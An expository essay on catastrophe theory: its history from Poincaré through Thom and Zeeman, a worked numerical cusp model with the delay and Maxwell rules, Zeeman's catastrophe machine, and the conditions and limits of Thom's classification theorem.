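# The rise and fall of catastrophe theory as a warning about threshold modeling

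## Catastrophe theory and its rise in the 1970s

Catastrophe theory is a branch of mathematics that describes how gradual causes can have abrupt effects. The French mathematician René Thom developed it in the late 1960s, and the British mathematician Christopher Zeeman made it famous in the 1970s, when he and others applied it to animal aggression, war, prison riots, stock market crashes and mental illness. It is a fairly small part of singularity theory, the study of the exceptional points at which smooth curves and surfaces fold over or come to a sharp tip.

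Catastrophe theory addresses how gradual changes can have sudden effects. A bridge under a slowly increasing load bends a little, then one day collapses. A patient man puts up with a noisy neighbour for months, then loses his temper over the noise of a door. Thom proposed that such sudden changes happen because a system can rest only in certain states, and a slow change in conditions can remove the state it is resting in.

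A strip of thin card, squeezed lengthwise between finger and thumb until it bows upward, shows how this works. If you press down on the middle with slowly increasing force, the strip at first only sags, then at some particular pressure snaps through and bows downward. The height of the middle is the *state variable*, x, which describes how the system behaves and may jump. The squeeze and the downward pressure are *control variables*, slowly changing causes that determine where the strip can rest. The *potential function*, V, is here the energy of the loaded strip at each height x and setting of the controls.

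V can be pictured as a landscape with a ball on it. The ball rolls down and stops in a hollow, and each hollow is a *stable state*, one to which the system returns after a small push. The squeezed card has two hollows, one for bowed up and one for bowed down, with a ridge between them. As the finger presses harder, the first hollow gets shallower, until it merges with the ridge and both disappear. The ball then rolls into the other hollow, and the card snaps into its other shape. A sudden jump like this from one stable state to another, while the causes change smoothly, is called a *catastrophe*. The word doesn't imply a disaster, although Zeeman, who used the same cardboard example in his article *Catastrophe Theory* (*Scientific American*, April 1976), remarked that the buckling of a bridge girder is a catastrophe in both senses.

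A catastrophe model is a type of *threshold model*, a model in which behaviour changes in kind when a quantity passes a critical value. In many threshold models, the modeller simply assumes the critical value, for example that people will sell above a certain price. In a catastrophe model, the modeller assumes a smooth potential function, and the threshold is the point where a hollow in that function flattens out. *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser, 2003) describes a second assumption that modellers usually make, that the state adjusts quickly while the controls change slowly, so the system is nearly always at rest in a hollow. Much then depends on whether the system has a potential function at all, and on how anyone knows its shape. Mechanics supplies the function for the card, but nothing comparable supplies one for the man with the neighbour.

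### From Poincaré to Thom

The mathematics of catastrophe theory is much older than the name. Rosser traces it to Henri Poincaré, who in the 1880s was studying how three bodies move under one another's gravity and wanted to know whether the planets would stay within bounds, fly off or collide. Poincaré also asked what happens to such a system if its equations change slightly. Sometimes the general pattern of motion survives, a property mathematicians call *structural stability*. A resting state can also split into several as a quantity in the equations passes a particular value, a change called a *bifurcation*. The Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold, whose list of forerunners Rosser reports, found the first clear treatment of a stable cusp in Christiaan Huygens's 1654 work on caustics, the bright curves that reflected light makes on the surface of a cup of coffee.

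In 1931, Marston Morse showed that slightly altering a smooth function can turn one "degenerate" point, where the function is flat but has neither a top nor a bottom, into two ordinary ones. The curve x³ has a degenerate point at zero. Subtracting a small multiple of x from x³ creates a shallow hollow on one side of zero and a low hill on the other. When the alteration is reversed, the hollow and the hill meet and vanish, as happens with the bowed card when it snaps.

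In 1955 the American mathematician Hassler Whitney asked what features a smooth map of one plane onto another can typically have. When a bedsheet is pressed flat onto a table, for example, the cloth doubles back on itself along some lines, and at isolated points two such lines meet and the doubling ends. Whitney proved that these two features, the *fold* and the *cusp*, are the only ones that survive small disturbances of the map. Nearly all later applications of catastrophe theory used one or the other, and Rosser says that Whitney can be viewed as the theory's real inventor. That seems fair for the two shapes, but as Rosser also says, Thom proposed using them as a form of applied topology (topology is the study of the properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending).

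Thom came to catastrophe theory from pure mathematics. Born in Montbéliard, France, in 1923, he spent part of the war in Switzerland and Lyon, then studied at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, which admitted him only at his second attempt, according to Szpiro (2006), in *The Crash of Catastrophe Theory*. His 1951 thesis laid the foundations of cobordism, a way of classifying shapes by asking whether two of them together form the boundary of a third. It won him the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in 1958. He worked on singularities from the mid-1950s, and in 1964 he moved to the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques at Bures-sur-Yvette, near Paris, where he stayed until 1990.

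Zeeman dates Thom's first paper on catastrophe theory to 1968, while Rosser cites one from 1969. Thom's book, *Stabilité structurelle et morphogenèse*, followed in 1972, and an English translation by David Fowler of the University of Warwick had come out by the time of Zeeman's article. The book's most widely known result is that when a potential function governs a process and at most four controls act on it, the typical jumps take only seven basic forms, called the "elementary catastrophes". The fold needs one control and the cusp needs two. The other five include the swallowtail and the butterfly.

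### Thom's aims and Zeeman's

Morphogenesis, the second half of Thom's title, means the coming into being of form. Thom was thinking mainly of the embryo, which begins as a nearly featureless ball of cells and folds itself into an animal. Zeeman names the biologists D'Arcy Thompson and C. H. Waddington as the inspiration. The historian Aubin (1998), in *A Cultural History of Catastrophes and Chaos*, lists linguistics among Thom's resources, along with topology and embryology. But Thom's aim extended well beyond embryos. In the introduction to his book, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Catastrophe Theory and Psychoanalysis*, he offered a formal structure for attacking any problem about the emergence of form. In a passage on *the independence of the substrate*, he went on to claim that one could build a "purely geometrical theory of morphogenesis" that took no account of what the forms were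 made of or what forces made them. He admitted that an experimentalist used to living matter might find this hard to believe. He traced the idea to Thompson's *On Growth and Form*, which lacked the mathematics to justify it.

The argument for such an ambition rests on structural stability. No two embryos develop under exactly the same conditions, and no experimenter ever repeats an experiment exactly. If people still recognise the same form again and again, the process behind it must survive small disturbances, and a model of it should too. So if mathematicians can list all the structurally stable ways in which a jump can happen, they have listed the ways in which forms can typically appear and disappear, whatever the material. The step from "recurrent" to "structurally stable" is persuasive, but the further step to "one of the seven" requires a potential function and a limit on the number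 of controls, and neither can be taken for granted in an embryo.

Thom did not expect catastrophe theory to produce forecasts. Rosser calls him the abstract theoretician and philosopher of the pair, and quotes him as saying in 1975 that the theory could give no answer to the great problems that torment mankind, but that it favoured "a dialectical, Heraclitean view of the universe", after the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who saw the world as perpetual strife and change. Tsatsanis (2012), in *On René Thom's Significance for Mathematics and Philosophy*, describes a programme to turn thought and language into geometry, which Thom called semiophysics. The title of Thom's book of interviews, *To Predict is not to Explain* (2010 in English), reflects his ranking of explanation above prediction. Tsatsanis, who edited the translation, writes in his introduction that for Thom the theory was a methodology,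 and quotes Thom's later remark that mathematicians might think it a "dubious" one.

Zeeman was born in Yokohama in 1925 to a Danish father and a British mother and grew up in England. After serving in the Royal Air Force, he studied at Cambridge, where he too became a topologist. In 1964 he founded the mathematics department at the new University of Warwick, which quickly gained an international reputation under him. He took up catastrophe theory during a sabbatical with Thom at Bures-sur-Yvette and used it to build models. He would choose a behaviour and the two or so causes that seemed to control it, draw the surface that the theory allowed, work out from it where jumps should occur, and look for them. Thom had offered a philosophy of form, which did not need to make specific predictions, but Zeeman's approach committed him to claims that could be checked. He built models of the heartbeat,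 the nerve impulse and the early embryo, though he wrote in 1976 that most of his own work had been in the human sciences.

### How the theory spread

Much of catastrophe theory's spread came through ordinary academic work, done with unusual energy. Zeeman's undergraduate course at Warwick regularly filled the room. In 1973 he gave a graduate course that included a complete proof of Thom's classification. His student David Trotman wrote up the notes, and thousands of copies circulated worldwide. In 1974 Zeeman spoke on applications at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Vancouver. Thom's book also sold extremely well for a work that few laymen could follow, though Szpiro says that many buyers never opened it.

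The name helped the theory's rise. Thom had called the jumps catastrophes, and according to Rosser, Zeeman coined "catastrophe theory". In English, the word "catastrophe" suggests disasters such as earthquakes. Rosser points out that it is milder in French, where people will call a small social blunder a catastrophe.

Zeeman's *Scientific American* article then introduced the theory to a general scientific readership. He told readers that the proof of Thom's theorem was difficult but that they could understand and apply the elementary catastrophes without it. He listed five marks of a cusp, including sudden jumps and behaviour that clusters at two extremes, and advised anyone who noticed one of them in a process to look for the other four. If more than one turned up, the process was a candidate for the model. The test was easy to pass, because many processes jump and cluster for reasons unrelated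 to a cusp. Zeeman did say "candidate", but a hurried reader could easily assume that passing the test confirmed the model.

By then the theory had already been applied to a wide range of subjects. The article moves from fighting dogs and territorial fish through quarrels, war policy, the stock market and anorexia to boiling liquids and the light on the floor of a swimming pool. Rosser's survey of economics and neighbouring fields includes models of urban density and the revival of cities in medieval Europe, both from 1975, and of transport choice and fisheries, both from 1976. Szpiro adds that linguists saw catastrophes in sound shifts, historians in revolutions and traffic engineers in jams. His popular account cites no papers for any of these, so it is better evidence of the theory's reputation than of how much serious work each field produced. The science press stayed interested, and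 *Catastrophe Theory* (1977), a feature in Science News, looked back on what its subtitle called "The First Decade". Salvador Dalí later based paintings on the theory, and Jean-Luc Godard made a film about Thom.

Rosser speculates that catastrophe theory caught on when it did, and so fast, because radical political movements and violent shocks to food and oil prices in the early 1970s made the idea that huge, sudden changes might happen appealing, especially to dissident intellectuals. This is plausible, but his only evidence is that the dates coincide, and the lecture notes and the magazine article would explain a good part of the rise by themselves.

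Zeeman's article said that for 300 years scientists had built their models with the differential calculus of Newton and Leibniz, whose equations could describe only smooth change, while the world was full of jumps. Catastrophe theory could describe those jumps, he wrote, above all in biology and the social sciences, where other mathematics had achieved little, and it could become a mathematical language for the hitherto "inexact" sciences. This account oversimplified the history, since Poincaré had found bifurcations by studying differential equations, and the motion of a system towards the nearest minimum of V obeys a differential equation too. Thom had added a short list of the forms that jumps typically take, and it was reasonable to hope that the list would be useful to people who had no equations to start from.

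Zeeman was more careful about what he had achieved. He called his models of animal and human behaviour "phenomenological", meaning that they described a pattern without yet explaining it. They had only moved the question of why a dog behaves as it does to a more abstract level. In physics he could point to Michael Berry of the University of Bristol, who had used the theory to predict new results about caustics and fluid flow and had confirmed them by experiment. In embryology he thought that recent experiments in London and Edinburgh appeared to support some of his own predictions, although few biologists had tested Thom's ideas in the laboratory. Other people were proposing a growing number of models, and he looked forward to experimenters testing them over the coming decade. He said that nobody could judge the method's worth until then.

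Between 1976 and 1978, several mathematicians attacked most of the applications of catastrophe theory outside physics and engineering, and the theory lost its good reputation almost everywhere outside mathematics. Their objections centered on whether a model's threshold came from known equations, an analogy or a curve fitted to data. The same question applies to the models of sudden change that researchers now build for artificial intelligence.

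## The cusp model worked through with numbers

Most of the models in Zeeman's article use the cusp, the second of Thom's seven forms and the simplest in which a system can have two stable states under the same conditions. Its algebra needs only school calculus. In Zeeman's notation the potential function is

V = x⁴/4 − ax − bx²/2

where x is the state variable and a and b are the controls. The fourth power is there because a quartic is the simplest polynomial whose graph can have two hollows. A general quartic would also have a cubic term and a constant. Moving the zero point of x removes the cubic term, and the constant only raises or lowers the whole landscape, which leaves the hollows where they were.

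The term −ax tilts the landscape, so raising the control a pushes the state towards higher x. Zeeman calls a the *normal factor*. When the other control, b, is positive, the term −bx²/2 raises a hump in the middle, and a big enough hump divides one hollow into two. He calls b the *splitting factor*. For the strip of card in the previous section, the squeeze is the splitting factor and the finger's downward pressure is the normal factor (with a minus sign, since it pushes the card down).

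### Finding the equilibria and the boundary

A ball can rest only where the landscape is level, which means where the slope of V is zero. Differentiating V with respect to x gives x³ − a − bx, so the equilibria are the solutions of

x³ − bx − a = 0

A cubic equation has either one real solution or three, except in borderline cases where two coincide. When there are three, the outer two are hollows and the middle one is the ridge between them.

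The second derivative, 3x² − b, separates hollows from ridges. It is positive at the bottom of a hollow and negative on top of a ridge. A hollow that is about to merge with a ridge must therefore have 3x² − b = 0, or b = 3x². Putting this into the equilibrium equation gives a = x³ − 3x³ = −2x³. To get rid of x, square a and cube b: a² = 4x⁶ and b³ = 27x⁶. Hence

27a² = 4b³

On a graph with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis, this boundary consists of two curves that meet in a sharp point, the cusp, at the origin and spread apart as b grows. The landscape has two hollows between the curves and one everywhere else. Away from the cusp, each curve is a line of folds, where one hollow and the ridge vanish together.

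Two other authors write the equation for the boundary differently, but the curve has the same shape. Robbin (2013), in *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market*, swaps the two letters and flips the signs, which gives 4a³ + 27b² = 0. Deakin, in a school-level article also called *Catastrophe Theory*, also leaves out the fractions and gets 8a³ + 27b² = 0.

### The case b = 3

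With b = 3, the boundary formula becomes 27a² = 108, so a = 2 or a = −2. The table shows where the hollows and the ridge lie for several values of a.

| a | Lower hollow | Ridge | Upper hollow |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | none | none |
| −2 | −2 | merged with the upper hollow at 1 | vanishing |
| −1 | −1.88 | 0.35 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | −0.35 | 1.88 |
| 2 | vanishing | merged with the lower hollow at −1 | 2 |
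| 3 | none | none | 2.10 |

The table lists the equilibria, but describing how the state moves among them requires a further assumption. The usual one is that x moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope of V. *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (Harré, Harris and McCallum, 2019) gives this as a differential equation. As before, we assume the controls change slowly enough to keep x near the bottom of its hollow.

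Suppose a starts at −3 and slowly rises. The state begins at x = −2.10, the only hollow. When a passes −2, an upper hollow appears, but a ridge separates it from the state, which stays on the lower branch and rises slowly to −1.73 at a = 0 and −1.53 at a = 1. At a = 2 the lower hollow disappears. The equilibrium equation there is x³ − 3x − 2 = 0, which factorises as (x + 1)²(x − 2) = 0. The repeated solution at −1 is where the lower hollow merges with the ridge. The solution at 2 is the only hollow left, so the state jumps from x = −1 to x = 2.

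When a falls again, the state doesn't jump back at a = 2, because the upper hollow is still there. It follows the upper branch down until a = −2, where the equation is (x − 1)²(x + 2) = 0, and then jumps from x = 1 to x = −2.

An observer gets rather little warning of the jump. The state moves by 0.20 as a rises from 0 to 1, by another 0.35 as a rises to 1.9, and by 0.18 over the last 0.1 before the jump. Most of the curve's steepening comes close to the end.

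Reducing b shrinks both the jump and the range of a with two hollows. For b = 1 the boundary lies at a = ±0.385, and the upward jump goes from x = −0.58 to x = 1.15. The jump is a little over half as big as before, and the range is less than a fifth as wide (0.77 instead of 4). For b = −1 the equilibrium equation is x³ + x = a. The left-hand side always rises with x, so each value of a has exactly one solution. As a goes from −2 to 2, x moves smoothly from −1 to 1, and no jump occurs in either direction.

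### The five properties

All five of Zeeman's marks of a cusp appear in these numbers. When b = 3 and a is between −2 and 2, the state can rest at either of two values. This is *bimodality*, and a large group of similar systems would show two common values with few cases between them. The *sudden jumps* happen at a = 2 and a = −2, and the gap between those two values of a is *hysteresis*. At a = 1 and b = 3, x could be either −1.53 or 1.88, depending on the system's history.

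The *inaccessible middle* is the range of x in which the system never settles. With b = 3, every equilibrium between −1 and 1 has a negative second derivative, so it is unstable. The state crosses this range only when it jumps. With b = 1 the range narrows to between −0.58 and 0.58, and with b = −1 it disappears.

*Divergence* appears when b changes instead of a. Suppose two systems have b = −1, one with a = 0.01 and the other with a = −0.01. Their states are about 0.01 and −0.01, a difference few instruments could detect. As b rises slowly to 3 in both, the first system follows the upper branch to about 1.73 and the second follows the lower branch to about −1.73. The states now differ by nearly 3.5, although the normal factor still differs by only 0.02.

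In the cusp model, a system can also move from one branch to the other without jumping. Suppose it starts on the lower branch at a = −1, b = 3, where x = −1.88. If b falls to −1, a rises to 1, and b then returns to 3, x climbs steadily through −0.68 and 0.68 to 1.88, because the path goes around the cusp point. If a then returns to −1, both controls are back where they began, but x is 1.53 instead of −1.88. This smooth route between branches is one of the few things the second control adds to a model with one control and a fixed threshold.

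### Two rules for when the jump happens

The worked example used the *delay rule*, under which the state stays in its hollow until that hollow vanishes. This rule is also commonly called the perfect delay convention, as in Diener and Poston's *On the Perfect Delay Convention or the Revolt of the Slaved Variables*. A rival, *Maxwell's rule*, keeps the state in the deepest hollow, so it switches as soon as another becomes deeper.

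The two rules give very different answers for the same V. With b = 3 and a = 0, the landscape is symmetrical and both hollows bottom out at V = −2.25. When a is above zero, the upper hollow is deeper. Maxwell's rule therefore puts the switch at a = 0 whichever way a is moving, and as a rises the state jumps from −1.73 to 1.73. This removes the hysteresis, but the jump is bigger than under the delay rule. At a = 1, a system following the delay rule as a rises would still be on the lower branch, in a hollow 3.4 units shallower than the other one.

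Water normally follows Maxwell's rule, boiling and condensing at the same temperature for a given pressure. Zeeman attributes this to the model's averaging over a great many particles. But a careful experimenter can heat liquid water well beyond its boiling point, and the water then follows the delay rule at least part of the way. Deakin cautions that mechanical systems need a different rule from the liquid and gas, so the analogy between them is inexact.

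Random disturbance explains much of the difference. The ridge stands 2.25 units above the lower hollow at a = 0, 0.78 units above it at a = 1, and only 0.02 units above it at a = 1.9. Small random knocks will probably push the system over the ridge somewhat before a = 2, and large ones may do so much earlier. Harré and colleagues set out a noisy version of the model that gives a probability for each value of x. In the simplest case, where the noise is equally strong everywhere, the most likely value over the long run is the bottom of the deepest hollow. The system therefore comes close to Maxwell's rule when the noise is strong and the wait is long, and close to the delay rule when the noise is weak and the control moves faster. *Cusps and butterflies*, a paper on marine ecosystems, adds that hysteresis and divergence may not occur in a noisy system at all.

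Knowing V is therefore not enough to locate a threshold. For b = 3, a modeller who had the landscape exactly right but chose the wrong rule could still misplace the threshold by 2 units of a, half the width of the two-hollow region.

### The catastrophe machine

Zeeman invented a toy that lets anyone test this on a desk. A cardboard disc is pinned through its centre to a board so that it can turn. Two rubber bands, each about as long when slack as the disc is wide, are attached to one point near the rim. The other end of one band is pinned to the board some way beyond the disc, and the other end of the second band is held by hand on the opposite side. The state variable is the angle of the disc. The controls are the two coordinates of the hand (Cazzolli, Misseroni and Dal Corso, 2020, *Elastica catastrophe machine*).

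The disc turns smoothly for most movements of the hand, but in one region it sometimes swings suddenly to the other side. If you mark the position of your hand each time this happens, the marks form a diamond with inward-curving sides and four sharp points. The American Mathematical Society's *The Catastrophe Machine* shows Zeeman's original version, which was about a metre high and had the diamond roughly chalked in.

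The disc has two stable angles when the hand is inside the diamond and one when it is outside. If the hand crosses from left to right near one of the points, the disc does not swing as the hand enters, but swings as it leaves on the right. On the way back, the disc swings only when the hand reaches the left-hand edge. This is hysteresis under the delay rule, with friction bringing the disc to rest at the bottom of a hollow. The points nearest to and farthest from the disc both behave this way. At the two side points, which Zeeman calls dual cusps, the landscape is inverted, with a single hollow between two ridges.

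Everything in the model can be measured, including the potential function, which is the energy in the stretched rubber. Heaton and Timme (2020), in *Catastrophe in elastic tensegrity frameworks*, use Hooke's law to calculate it for a version with a rigid bar in place of the disc. A band stretched by a distance s beyond its slack length stores energy ½cs², where c is its stiffness, and a slack band stores none. Adding the energies of the two bands gives the total for every angle and every position of the hand. From this total they compute the machine's stable positions and the boundary at which one of them disappears. They also show that moving the hand round a small closed loop may leave the machine in a different position from where it started, as in the detour above.

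The complete boundary is much more complicated than 27a² = 4b³, being part of a curve whose equation has degree 72. The short formula applies only near the tip of a cusp, and even there a and b are smooth combinations of the hand's coordinates, according to the explanation accompanying Geneva College's *Zeeman's Catastrophe Machine*.

Real rubber also follows Hooke's law only roughly, and Robbin admits that he doesn't know a good formula for its energy. He argues that this matters little for the general picture. If one plausible formula can be gradually blended into another, and every blend along the way is generic (it avoids exceptional cases), then both formulas give the same kind of landscape. The exact size and position of the diamond depend on the rubber, but you can find them with a pencil.

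Cazzolli and colleagues replaced the rubber bands with a thin flexible rod. They used the theory of bending to calculate where the rod should snap, built the device, and report that the experiments fully confirmed the theory. Using the cusp model is justified in a case like this because the forces are known in advance and an experiment can show that the predicted curve is in the wrong place.

### Telling a jump from a steep curve

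In catastrophe theory, a jump is a break in the resting state as a control changes, but the motion to the new state still takes time. With b = 3 and a just past the threshold at 2.1, a system at x = −1 starts moving at a speed of only 0.1, so the change is smooth and begins slowly. It still counts as a jump because there is no resting state along the way.

Many responses are steep but continuous. Differentiating the equilibrium equation shows that x changes with a at the rate 1/(3x² − b). For b = −1, this rate never exceeds 1. For b = −0.1, it reaches 10 at a = 0. The curve looks almost vertical there on a graph, but the system can rest at every value of x along it.

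Unlike that curve, the one for b = 0.1 has a true jump. The table gives the resting state at four values of a.

| a | State if b = 0.1 (jump) | State if b = −0.1 (no jump) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.03 | −0.97 |
| −0.5 | −0.84 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.97 |

An observer with these four measurements and an error of 0.1 in each could not tell the two systems apart, because both appear to jump from about −0.8 to about 0.8. The second system has no jump, and the first has a jump of only 0.55, which happens at a = 0.012 on the way up and a = −0.012 on the way down.

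Finer measurement would distinguish the continuous curve from the broken one. On the continuous curve, a step of 0.001 in a can never change x by more than 0.01, and smaller steps give smaller changes. On the broken curve, one step always changes x by at least 0.55, however small the steps become. But the observer needs measurements very close to the threshold, and nobody studying wars or market crashes can arrange to get them. The statistical tests that researchers later developed to tell such curves apart are limited by the same lack of data.

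Running the control up and then down again helps distinguish a jump from a steep continuous curve, which has no hysteresis. But if the control moves too fast for the state to keep up, x lags in both directions and traces a loop even when b = −1. Slowing the control shrinks this false loop towards nothing, whereas a loop caused by two hollows keeps most of its width unless the slower run gives noise time to carry the state over the ridge. The absence of a loop doesn't prove that the response is continuous either, because a system that follows Maxwell's rule jumps without hysteresis.

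Averages can also conceal a jump. If a thousand strips of card each snap at a slightly different load, their average height falls smoothly as the load rises, even though each strip drops abruptly when it snaps.

Some researchers look for warning signs before the threshold instead. After a small push, the state returns to the bottom of its hollow at a rate set by the second derivative, 3x² − b. On the lower branch with b = 3, this rate drops from 6 at a = 0 to zero at a = 2, so recovery slows as the jump approaches, an effect called *critical slowing down*. It also occurs on steep continuous curves. With b = −0.1, the rate drops from 2.9 at a = −1 to 0.1 at a = 0, so recovery becomes 29 times slower, but no jump follows. *Cusps and butterflies* warns that critical slowing down also appears in ecosystems whose shifts are smooth and only resemble a threshold.

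## What Thom's theorem proves and what it leaves out

Every number in the worked example came from one formula, x⁴/4 − ax − bx²/2. Nobody has written down a potential function for the behaviour of a dog or a government, so a modeller who draws a cusp for either needs a reason to think that the function looks like this quartic. Zeeman used Thom's theorem as that reason.

Thom's theorem covers systems with at most four control parameters that settle at local minima of a smooth potential function. For all but exceptional functions, wherever such a system gains or loses a resting state, the potential nearby can be put into one of seven forms by a smooth change of coordinates.

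The theorem holds for any number of state variables. Zeeman points out that x could stand for the states of billions of neurons, all changing together. When a hollow disappears, the landscape typically flattens in one direction, or at most two, and stays curved in all the others. In the potential x⁴/4 − ax − bx²/2 + y² + z², for example, y and z rest at zero for all values of a and b, so only x can jump. The theorem guarantees coordinates in which a far bigger system looks much like this near the jump. But the x in those coordinates is whatever combination of the original variables jumps, and an observer may not have thought to measure it.

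### The exact statement

Thom formulated the theorem, and Bernard Malgrange, John Mather and others proved it. *Elementary Catastrophe Theory* (Michor, 1985), a set of lecture notes containing a full proof, states it for n state variables and r controls. The theorem starts with a smooth function f of all n + r variables. The points where f is level in every state direction form the equilibrium set, M. For the cusp, M is the pleated surface x³ − bx − a = 0. Ignoring the state variables flattens M onto the space of controls. With two controls, this is the same operation as pressing Whitney's bedsheet onto the table.

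For every f in a certain large class, M is a smooth surface of r dimensions. Each point where the flattened M folds over is "locally equivalent" to one of a finite number of types, called the elementary catastrophes. A small change in f doesn't alter the type.

The large class is an open and dense set of functions, called *generic*. The set is dense because an arbitrarily small adjustment can make any smooth function generic, and open because a generic function stays generic under any small enough adjustment. The family x⁴/4 − bx²/2, with b as its only control, is not generic. As b rises through zero, its single minimum splits into two equally deep ones, and a plot of its equilibria against b forms a symmetrical fork. Adding a term as small as 0.001x turns the fork into an unbroken curve and a separate fold.

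Local equivalence means that smooth, reversible changes of coordinates turn one picture into the other within some neighbourhood of the point, though that neighbourhood may be very small. These changes can stretch and bend the axes but not crease them. The new controls can combine the old ones but cannot depend on the state.

Nothing so far connects f to a real system. In *Catastrophe Theory and the Problem of Stellar Collapse*, Casti (1974) makes that connection by assuming that the system seeks a local minimum of f, which he calls the fundamental assumption. He adds that f only has to exist. Users of the theory need not know it, and in most cases it will be too complicated to determine. This made the theorem very attractive to people who had no equations for their systems, but it also let them apply the theorem without checking its main condition.

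The seven types, in the form in which Zeeman's article lists them, are these.

| Type | Controls | State variables | Potential function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 1 | 1 | x³/3 − ax |
| Cusp | 2 | 1 | x⁴/4 − ax − bx²/2 |
| Swallowtail | 3 | 1 | x⁵/5 − ax − bx²/2 − cx³/3 |
| Butterfly | 4 | 1 | x⁶/6 − ax − bx²/2 − cx³/3 − dx⁴/4 |
| Hyperbolic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ + y³ + ax + by + cxy |
| Elliptic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ − xy² + ax + by + c(x² + y²) |
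| Parabolic umbilic | 4 | 2 | x²y + y⁴ + ax + by + cx² + dy² |

### Five controls and more

Accounts differ on how many types there are beyond four controls. Casti counts eleven for five controls and infinitely many for six. Rosser also gives eleven for five, but says in one place that the list becomes infinite beyond eleven dimensions, and in another that this happens with more than five controls and "more than two control parameters", presumably a slip for state variables. Michor's count resolves most of the disagreement because it also depends on the number of state variables.

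| Controls | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types with one state variable | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Types with two | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 14 | infinite |
| Types with three or more | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 11 | infinite | infinite |

The list becomes infinite because some landscapes have a number that no smooth change of coordinates can alter. With three state variables and six controls, a typical family can include a point where the landscape's lowest-order terms are cubic, such as x³ + y³ + z³ + kxyz. Different values of k generally give different types, and k can vary continuously. Casti mentions that a cruder, topological equivalence makes the list finite again, though he thinks smooth equivalence matters more for applications.

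Nobody disputes that the fold and the cusp are the only catastrophes on the theorem's list for two controls. Most of the controversial models had two controls, so the objections to them concern the theorem's conditions rather than the number of catastrophes it lists.

### The inference from a jump to a cusp

Zeeman states the theorem with its conditions, including that the process minimises or maximises some function. He then omits this condition when he concludes that whenever a continuous force has an abrupt effect, the process "must be described by a catastrophe". He also writes that with two causes the cusp is "the most complicated thing that can happen to the graph".

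1. A smoothly changing cause has an abrupt effect.
2. If so, the system rests at the low points of a smooth potential function, and one of these has vanished.
3. Two causes control the system.
4. The potential function is generic.
5. By Thom's theorem, the process is therefore a cusp.

An observer can mistake a steep curve for a jump, as the previous section showed. But suppose the jump is real.

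A potential function V always exists when a system has one state variable x whose rate of change depends only on x and the controls a and b. If dx/dt = g(x, a, b), then V is minus the integral of g with respect to x. This requires no physical assumptions, so x could be a price or a chemical concentration.

A system with two state variables, dx/dt = g and dy/dt = h, has to satisfy a further condition. If g and h are both slopes of one landscape V, the rate at which g changes with y must equal the rate at which h changes with x, since each is minus the same second derivative of V. Two functions chosen at random will almost never satisfy this. Predators and prey clearly violate it, because more prey makes the predators grow faster while more predators makes the prey grow slower, so the two rates have opposite signs. With ten state variables, 45 such equalities must hold.

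Harré and colleagues report a similar test for games. A standard form of potential exists only if, for any loop of three strategies, the payoffs for playing each strategy against the next add up to the same total in both directions. In rock, paper, scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the payoffs for rock against scissors, scissors against paper and paper against rock add up to 3. The reverse loop adds up to −3, so the game has no potential of this form, as the cycle of wins might suggest.

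The dog model's single state variable, x, measures behaviour on a scale from flight to attack, but it doesn't fully describe the dog's state. Two dogs with the same posture and the same measured levels of rage and fear may be about to do different things because their brains are in different states. How fast x changes then depends on more than x and the controls, so the easy construction of V fails. Zeeman accepts that the dog's behaviour comes from a huge network of neurons, so he needs a potential function for the network.

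Rosser reports that the economist Yves Balasko, who had applied the theory himself, eventually sided with its critics because applications in economics rarely met the mathematical conditions, especially this one. But Rosser credits Tönu Puu's models of regional trade, which use the hyperbolic and elliptic umbilics, with meeting all the conditions.

**Jumps to a cycle.** A system can also jump without any hollow disappearing. Consider a point moving round the origin of a plane at constant speed of rotation, while its distance r from the origin changes according to

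dr/dt = r(a + r² − r⁴)

When a is below −0.25, the point spirals in to the origin and rests there. If a rises slowly, the point stays at rest until a = 0, when any tiny disturbance sends it spiralling out to a cycle of radius 1. If a then falls, the cycle shrinks to a radius of 0.71 at a = −0.25, after which the motion dies away. Between a = −0.25 and a = 0, the system can either rest or cycle.

An observer who recorded only r would find sudden jumps, two common values, hysteresis and an inaccessible range from 0 to 0.71. These are four of Zeeman's five marks, and he asked for only two before considering a process a candidate for a cusp. But the jump at a = 0 belongs to none of the seven types. The state of rest stays where it is and turns unstable, rather than meeting another state and vanishing. Mathematicians call this a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, and it needs only one control.

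Zeeman acknowledged this gap. An *attractor* is any state or repeating pattern of states towards which a system moves, and the theorem covers only attractors that are single points. He cited the alpha rhythm as evidence that the brain also has cyclic attractors, and said that the rules for jumps between those were not yet known. He wrote that there was not yet a complete theory of brain dynamics, but that the elementary catastrophes still gave meaningful models of some brain activity. That may be so, but one can't tell from a jump alone which activity they fit.

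Zeeman gave a physical reason for the limit of four controls. He argued that a process determined by position and time, such as the development of an embryo, can't need more than four, since the world has three dimensions of space and one of time. Critics, including the mathematician John Guckenheimer, objected that a system governed by a potential function can't properly take time as a control. Rosser lists this objection among the main mathematical complaints.

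The theory treats the state as rolling downhill on a landscape that stays still. If time is one of the controls, the landscape changes as the state moves. For example, the cusp with b = 3 should jump upwards at a = 2. If a rises by 0.01 in each unit of time, the state crosses the middle at about a = 2.07, and if a rises ten times as fast, it crosses at about 2.3. The error is small when a changes slowly compared with the speed at which the system adjusts, but the modeller needs to establish this separately because no classification of landscapes includes that speed.

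The theorem also does not account for the direction of time. It allows coordinate changes that mix the controls freely, so they can replace time with a combination of time and position. This does not affect the type of singularity, but it can obscure the order in which an embryo's tissues form.

Thom's answer was to embed the catastrophe in a larger system that includes time. This works when the system's path cuts cleanly across the catastrophe set in the larger space, rather than just touching it or running along it. Most paths do, so the answer is reasonable, but the modeller then has to know the same things about a second, larger system.

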